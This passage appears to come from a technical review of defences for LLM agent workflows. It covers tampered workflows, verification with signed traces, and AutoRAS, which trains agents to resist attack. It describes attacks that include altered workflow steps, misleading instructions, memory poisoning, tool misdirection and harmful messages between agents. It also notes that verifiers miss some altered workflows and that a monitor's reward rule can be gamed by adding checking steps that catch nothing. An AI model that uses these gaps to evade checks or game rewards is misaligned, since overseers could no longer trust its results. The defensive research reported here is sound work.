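| Steps deleted | 14.8 | 79.8 |
| Steps reordered | 15.6 | 74.9 |
| Steps inserted | 16.8 | 74.7 |
| Steps substituted | 19.9 | 69.7 |

In Li and colleagues' results, deletion does the most damage and substitution the least, although they call substitution and insertion the most damaging edits, with an average loss of 75.60%. The largest single fall came from reordering, which lowered LongChat-13B's score on MathQA by 73.16 percentage points, from 83.53% to 10.37%.

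Agents lost more points on MathQA than on FEVER (56 against 33 on average), and Li and colleagues suggest that tasks which depend more on the workflow are more vulnerable. This makes sense for a long calculation, where one wrong step makes the later ones wrong too, while an agent that could solve the task without help has a better chance of ignoring bad guidance. But the figures are weak evidence for this, because the agents also started from a higher score on MathQA. They lost almost the same share of the tasks they had solved before, 75% on MathQA and 74% on FEVER. Running the agents without a workflow would show how much each task depends on one.

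Such a test would also show whether an altered workflow is worse than no workflow at all. The FEVER results suggest it is. The dataset has three labels for each claim, so random guessing should get about a third of them right, yet agents with altered workflows averaged under 15%. Either the workflows led the agents to wrong answers or the agents produced answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

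Stronger models might lose less performance to tampering. In ResiliBench, most models coped fairly well with flawed plans, although no attacker had chosen those flaws to do as much harm as possible.

### Comparing a workflow with signed traces

A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a file since its publisher signed it. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains how to check a whole skill directory this way, and warns that a signature does not prove a skill is safe. If the publisher signs a harmful skill, the check will still succeed.

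Li and colleagues' four-step defence signs the traces of real runs instead. A workflow in their repository comes with evidence of what agents did, and an agent that downloads the workflow compares it with that evidence.

1. Each contributing agent signs its trace $\tau$ before uploading it:

$$\sigma_\tau=\text{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\mathcal{C}(\tau))\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ writes the trace in a standard format, $H$ reduces it to a short fingerprint, and $sk$ is the agent's private key. Changing the trace changes the fingerprint, so the old signature no longer matches. Someone who takes over the repository can't make a new signature without the key.

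2. The server filters the traces. It compares runs of the same task and flags those whose results disagree with the rest or whose embeddings lie far from the others. Later traces from an agent that repeatedly submits suspicious ones count for less.

3. The downloading agent checks the signatures, then compares each workflow step with several traces. Fixed rules check the order of the steps and how they change the data. A language model, Qwen3-8B, judges whether the traces support the step's description. The agent accepts the step only if it satisfies the fixed rules and more than a set share of the traces support it.

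4. The agent fetches traces only for the path it is taking. In the coding workflow, it would first fetch evidence for the drafts, the vote and the test, and would need evidence for the repair step only if the test failed.

The filter in step 2 adds less than its accuracy suggests. It classified 92.78% of traces correctly, but 90% of the traces in that test were valid, so accepting every trace would have scored 90%. On MBPP, the filter scored 89.37%.

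The order rule in step 3 can't detect a missing step by itself, because the remaining steps still appear in the right order in the traces, so the language model has to detect the gap. It seems to do this well, since deletions needed fewer traces for reliable detection than insertions or reorderings. Detection improved up to about ten traces per step and then levelled off.

Fetching evidence as the workflow runs saves time but delays some of the checks. If a later branch fails, the agent stops, but it has already carried out the earlier steps. This matters little for a mathematics problem, but much more if one of those steps sent an email or made a payment.

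### What the missed fifth means

The defence detected 79.97% of altered workflows on average. Its F1 score, which combines the share of altered workflows it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 85.26% on the mixed benchmark. Asking a model to judge the workflows without any traces caught only 47%, so the traces clearly help. (A second table for the same verifier implies a detection rate of about 77.5% with identical F1 scores, so one of the tables probably contains an error.)

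About one altered workflow in five still passes the verifier. If those workflows are as harmful as the average one in the experiment, an agent that follows one fails about three-quarters of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. The wider effect depends on whether different agents miss the same workflows. If their errors are independent, one of them will soon detect a popular altered workflow and can warn the others, but if they all use the same verifier and traces, they may all miss it.

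The defence also rejects about 15% of sound workflows, which is a serious problem where tampering is rare. If altered workflows were as rare as confirmed malicious skills were in the collection of 98,380, a repository of 10,000 workflows would contain 16 altered ones. The defence would catch about 13 of them and reject almost 1,460 sound workflows. *MalSkills* shows a milder version of this effect in practice. Its detector was less precise in public registries, where 400 of the 620 skills it flagged were malicious, than on a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad skills.

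An agent can keep some workflows that fail a check. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a person approve each irreversible action of an unverified skill, while a verified skill needs approval only for actions outside its declared abilities. Applied to workflows, the same rule would let users keep a sound workflow after a false alarm, but it would interrupt them more often.

On the four benchmarks, checking added 8% to 20% to the running time, or at most about a second. For workflows with many branches, detection took up to 382 seconds, compared with up to 887 seconds when the agent fetched traces for every path.

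Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, and that the defence relies on most contributing agents being honest. They also report only detection results, not how many tasks agents solve with the defence switched on, which would account for any tasks lost because good workflows were rejected.

### AutoRAS: a workflow as a sequence of symbols

Signed traces protect a stored workflow, but hostile text can still reach the agents while an untampered workflow is running. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2026) trains a generator to write a workflow for each query that withstands such text. It trains for correct answers and few failures during execution, whereas RobustFlow trains for consistent structure when the wording changes.

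AutoRAS writes a workflow as a sequence of up to 16 symbols, called primitives, from a vocabulary of 17. Some are actions, such as answering directly, reasoning step by step, writing code, combining answers or refining one. Five are safety actions: removing hostile instructions from the input, judging a question independently of other agents' claims, checking planned tool calls, auditing the steps so far, and settling disagreements between agents. The rest control the workflow's structure, such as whether steps run in sequence or in parallel.

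A compiler reads the sequence from left to right and keeps unfinished parts on a stack. Suppose the workflow should clean the input, let three agents solve the problem separately and then combine their answers:

| Next primitive | On the stack afterwards | Arrows added |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | filter | none |
| Solver, three times | filter, solver, solver, solver | none |
| Group three | filter, group of solvers | none |
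| Sequence | group of solvers | filter to each solver |
| Combine | group of solvers, combine | none |
| Sequence | combine | each solver to combine |

Some primitives are impossible at certain points. After the filter alone, "sequence" has only one part to work with, so it can't draw an arrow. The compiler therefore gives the generator a mask $m$, which is 0 for every permitted primitive and $-\infty$ for the others. If $\ell(x)$ is the generator's score for primitive $x$, the probability of choosing it is

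$$P(x)=\frac{e^{\ell(x)+m(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{\ell(x')+m(x')}}$$

Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, the generator never picks an impossible primitive. MermaidFlow's checker, by contrast, rejects invalid graphs after a model has written them.

The mask guarantees a valid structure but doesn't guarantee that each step gets the information it needs. In the published code, the operator that combines answers inserts "Not provided" if it doesn't receive the problem, and the workflow continues to run.

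### Paying for robustness

After each run, a monitor (GPT-4o-mini) reads the execution trace and looks for failures. The program then calculates a reward:

$$R=\alpha u+\rho\,(1-p)^{j}+\eta\,(1-p)^{k}-\beta c$$

Here $u$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor counts $j$ violations of safeguards against outside attacks and $k$ internal failures, such as lost context or needless repetition. The constant $p$ sets the penalty for each failure. Yue, Zhu and colleagues set $\rho$ and $\eta$ to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 0.2. If $p$ were 0.1, two internal failures would reduce the third term from 0.1 to 0.081. The robustness terms are deliberately small because higher weights made the workflows too defensive and lowered accuracy.

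The generator learns from this reward through trajectory balance, a method that makes it choose each design in proportion to its reward. For a design $\mathcal{X}$, training minimises

$$\big(\log P(\mathcal{X})+\log Z-\log R(\mathcal{X})\big)^2$$

where $Z$ is a learned constant. The expression is zero when $P(\mathcal{X})=R(\mathcal{X})/Z$. If there were only three possible designs, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the generator would learn to pick them 43%, 43% and 14% of the time. Ordinary reward maximisation might settle on one of the two good designs and forget the other.

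Trajectory balance did better than three other training or search methods that used the same primitives. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best of the three was a tree search. It scored 79.74% under attack, compared with 82.35% for AutoRAS, and cost 2.5 times as much.

Because AutoRAS keeps several good designs, it can also produce different workflows for the same request. It may therefore resist attacks well but score poorly on RobustFlow's measures of structural robustness.

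The monitor also writes warnings that describe the failures. The generator receives these warnings as part of its input, and another model, the analyser, uses them to adjust the prompts behind the action primitives.

### AutoRAS under attack

Yue, Zhu and colleagues compared AutoRAS with 11 other methods on four datasets: MMLU, search questions from MS MARCO, hard problems from MATH, and programming tasks from ProgramDev. All the workflows used GPT-4o-mini. The attacks gave agents misleading instructions, put false information into their memory, steered them to the wrong tools, or spread harmful messages from one agent to another. In systems with several agents, the attacks affected a randomly chosen half of the agents.

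The table shows average scores for AutoRAS and four of the other methods. GPTSwarm learns which agents to connect, and MaAS picks operators for each request.

| Method | Normal | Under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRAS | 74.27 | 72.14 | 2.13 |
| GPTSwarm | 65.82 | 60.35 | 5.47 |
| Vote among six answers | 60.57 | 54.96 | 5.61 |
| AFlow | 71.51 | 57.25 | 14.26 |
| MaAS | 68.72 | 50.29 | 18.43 |

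AutoRAS has the highest average both with and without an attack. AFlow scored higher than AutoRAS on ProgramDev without an attack (70.83% versus 66.67%), and the two tied at 62.50% under attack. The average drop for MaAS is uncertain, because its MMLU score under attack is 76.01% in one table and 66.01% in two others. The drop would be about 18 points with the higher score and 20 with the lower one.

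The average drop of 2.13 points comes from very few changed answers. AutoRAS lost a net one question out of 153 on MMLU, one out of 80 on MS MARCO, the equivalent of one task out of 24 on ProgramDev, and 12 problems out of 486 on MATH. The models also ran at temperature 1, so a second run without any attack could easily change the scores by as much. The comparison with AFlow and MaAS doesn't depend on such small differences, but determining whether the true drop is 1 point or 4 would require more questions or repeated runs.

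A published execution log marks the step that combines the answers as a target "protected by defense". The prompt for that step contains no hostile text, although no filter comes directly before it. Either a safeguard removed the text without leaving a record, or the test program withheld the attack. If the program withheld it because the workflow contained safety steps, the test would overstate how well those steps work.

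### Where the resistance comes from

Yue, Zhu and colleagues changed one part of AutoRAS at a time. Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy in per cent without and then with an attack.

| Version | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.01 / 82.35 | 57.41 / 54.94 |
| No written warnings | 78.43 / 71.90 | 55.51 / 46.87 |
| Random monitor | 81.17 / 79.74 | 55.14 / 53.50 |
| No reward for external robustness | 81.17 / 76.47 | 56.80 / 47.95 |
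| No reward for internal robustness | 80.39 / 79.74 | 54.00 / 53.56 |
| No prompt adjustment | 81.70 / 79.74 | 55.08 / 52.70 |
| No safety primitives | 81.70 / 75.16 | not tested |

Without the safety primitives, AutoRAS lost 6.54 points under attack on MMLU, more than GPTSwarm's 4.58, so its advantage on this benchmark depends on them. AFlow had no equivalent operators. Giving it the same five primitives would show how much of the remaining difference comes from AutoRAS's training.

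Removing the written warnings did the most damage on MMLU, which Yue, Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that feedback from execution matters most. But the random monitor, which reports each type of failure with 11% probability regardless of what happened, did almost as well as the real one. Under attack, random warnings raised the MMLU score by about 8 points compared with no warnings, and accurate ones added fewer than 3 more. Perhaps any warning makes the generator and the analyser more cautious. Telling the other agents to expect errors may have had a similar effect in the experiments with one faulty agent.

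The monitor agreed with human annotators on 94.89% of 900 yes-or-no judgements, but its accuracy is hard to judge from that figure. If failures were about as common as the random monitor's 11%, always answering "no failure" would match the annotators about 89% of the time.

One rule requires the monitor to report weak verification if a workflow lacks dedicated checking steps. The rule lists several such steps, including two of AutoRAS's safety actions. A generator can therefore earn a higher reward by adding one of these steps even if it catches nothing. This affects training more than the main results, because answers to multiple-choice and mathematics questions are right or wrong regardless of what the monitor reports. On ProgramDev, however, a model also judges whether each program meets its requirements.

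### What the protection costs

Training and testing AutoRAS on MMLU cost US$0.67, compared with $2.46 for AFlow and $0.33 for MaAS. Most of AFlow's cost was its search, at $2.21, while training AutoRAS cost $0.33. Running the finished workflows on the 153 test questions cost $0.33 with AutoRAS and $0.25 with AFlow. At these rates, AFlow would become cheaper overall after about 3,500 questions, but it would still be much easier to attack.

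Training took two to six hours, most of it spent waiting for model calls. The generator has only 4.29 million parameters and converged after about 30 training runs.

### Other models and new attacks

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so Yue, Zhu and colleagues also ran the MMLU test with three others. AutoRAS lost 1.96 points with DeepSeek-V3.1, 1.30 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1.31 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while AFlow lost between 13 and 18 points. But G-Designer, which generates the communication graph between agents, matched AutoRAS with DeepSeek, also losing 1.96 points. None of these models is current, so the size of the benefit for today's strongest models is unknown.

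The safety primitives closely match the attacks in the test. For example, one primitive checks tool calls, and one attack steers agents to the wrong tool. To test whether the protection extends further, Yue, Zhu and colleagues used stronger attacks from two other benchmarks that AutoRAS had not been trained on. Accuracy on MMLU was 81.17% and 81.70%, close to the 82.35% under the original attacks. On MS MARCO it was 86.25% and 85.00%, compared with 88.75%.

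These results are encouraging, but the new attacks were stronger versions of two familiar types. A harder test would be to train the generator without one type of attack and its matching safety primitive, then use that attack on it. Yue, Zhu and colleagues limit their claim to the kinds of attack they evaluated.

Other generators had equally small losses in their own tests. *RADAR* (2026) kept almost the same accuracy with two of five agents compromised, and *OFA-MAS* (2026) fell from 89.54% to 87.58% with one compromised. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the result depends heavily on the test. G-Designer lost 8.8 points on MMLU in the AutoRAS paper but 4.4% in the *OFA-MAS* test. *TopoDIM* (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and attacked one agent. In that test, G-Designer and two similar methods lost an average of only 0.43 points on programming problems.

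A generator's robustness also depends on the conditions it was trained under. In *CARD* (2026), a version of G-Designer trained under attack lost only 1.24 points on HumanEval when one agent was compromised, but it adapted poorly once that agent recovered. *CARD*'s own generator was trained under both attacked and normal conditions and did better under attack. A generator trained only under attack may keep avoiding an agent after it recovers.
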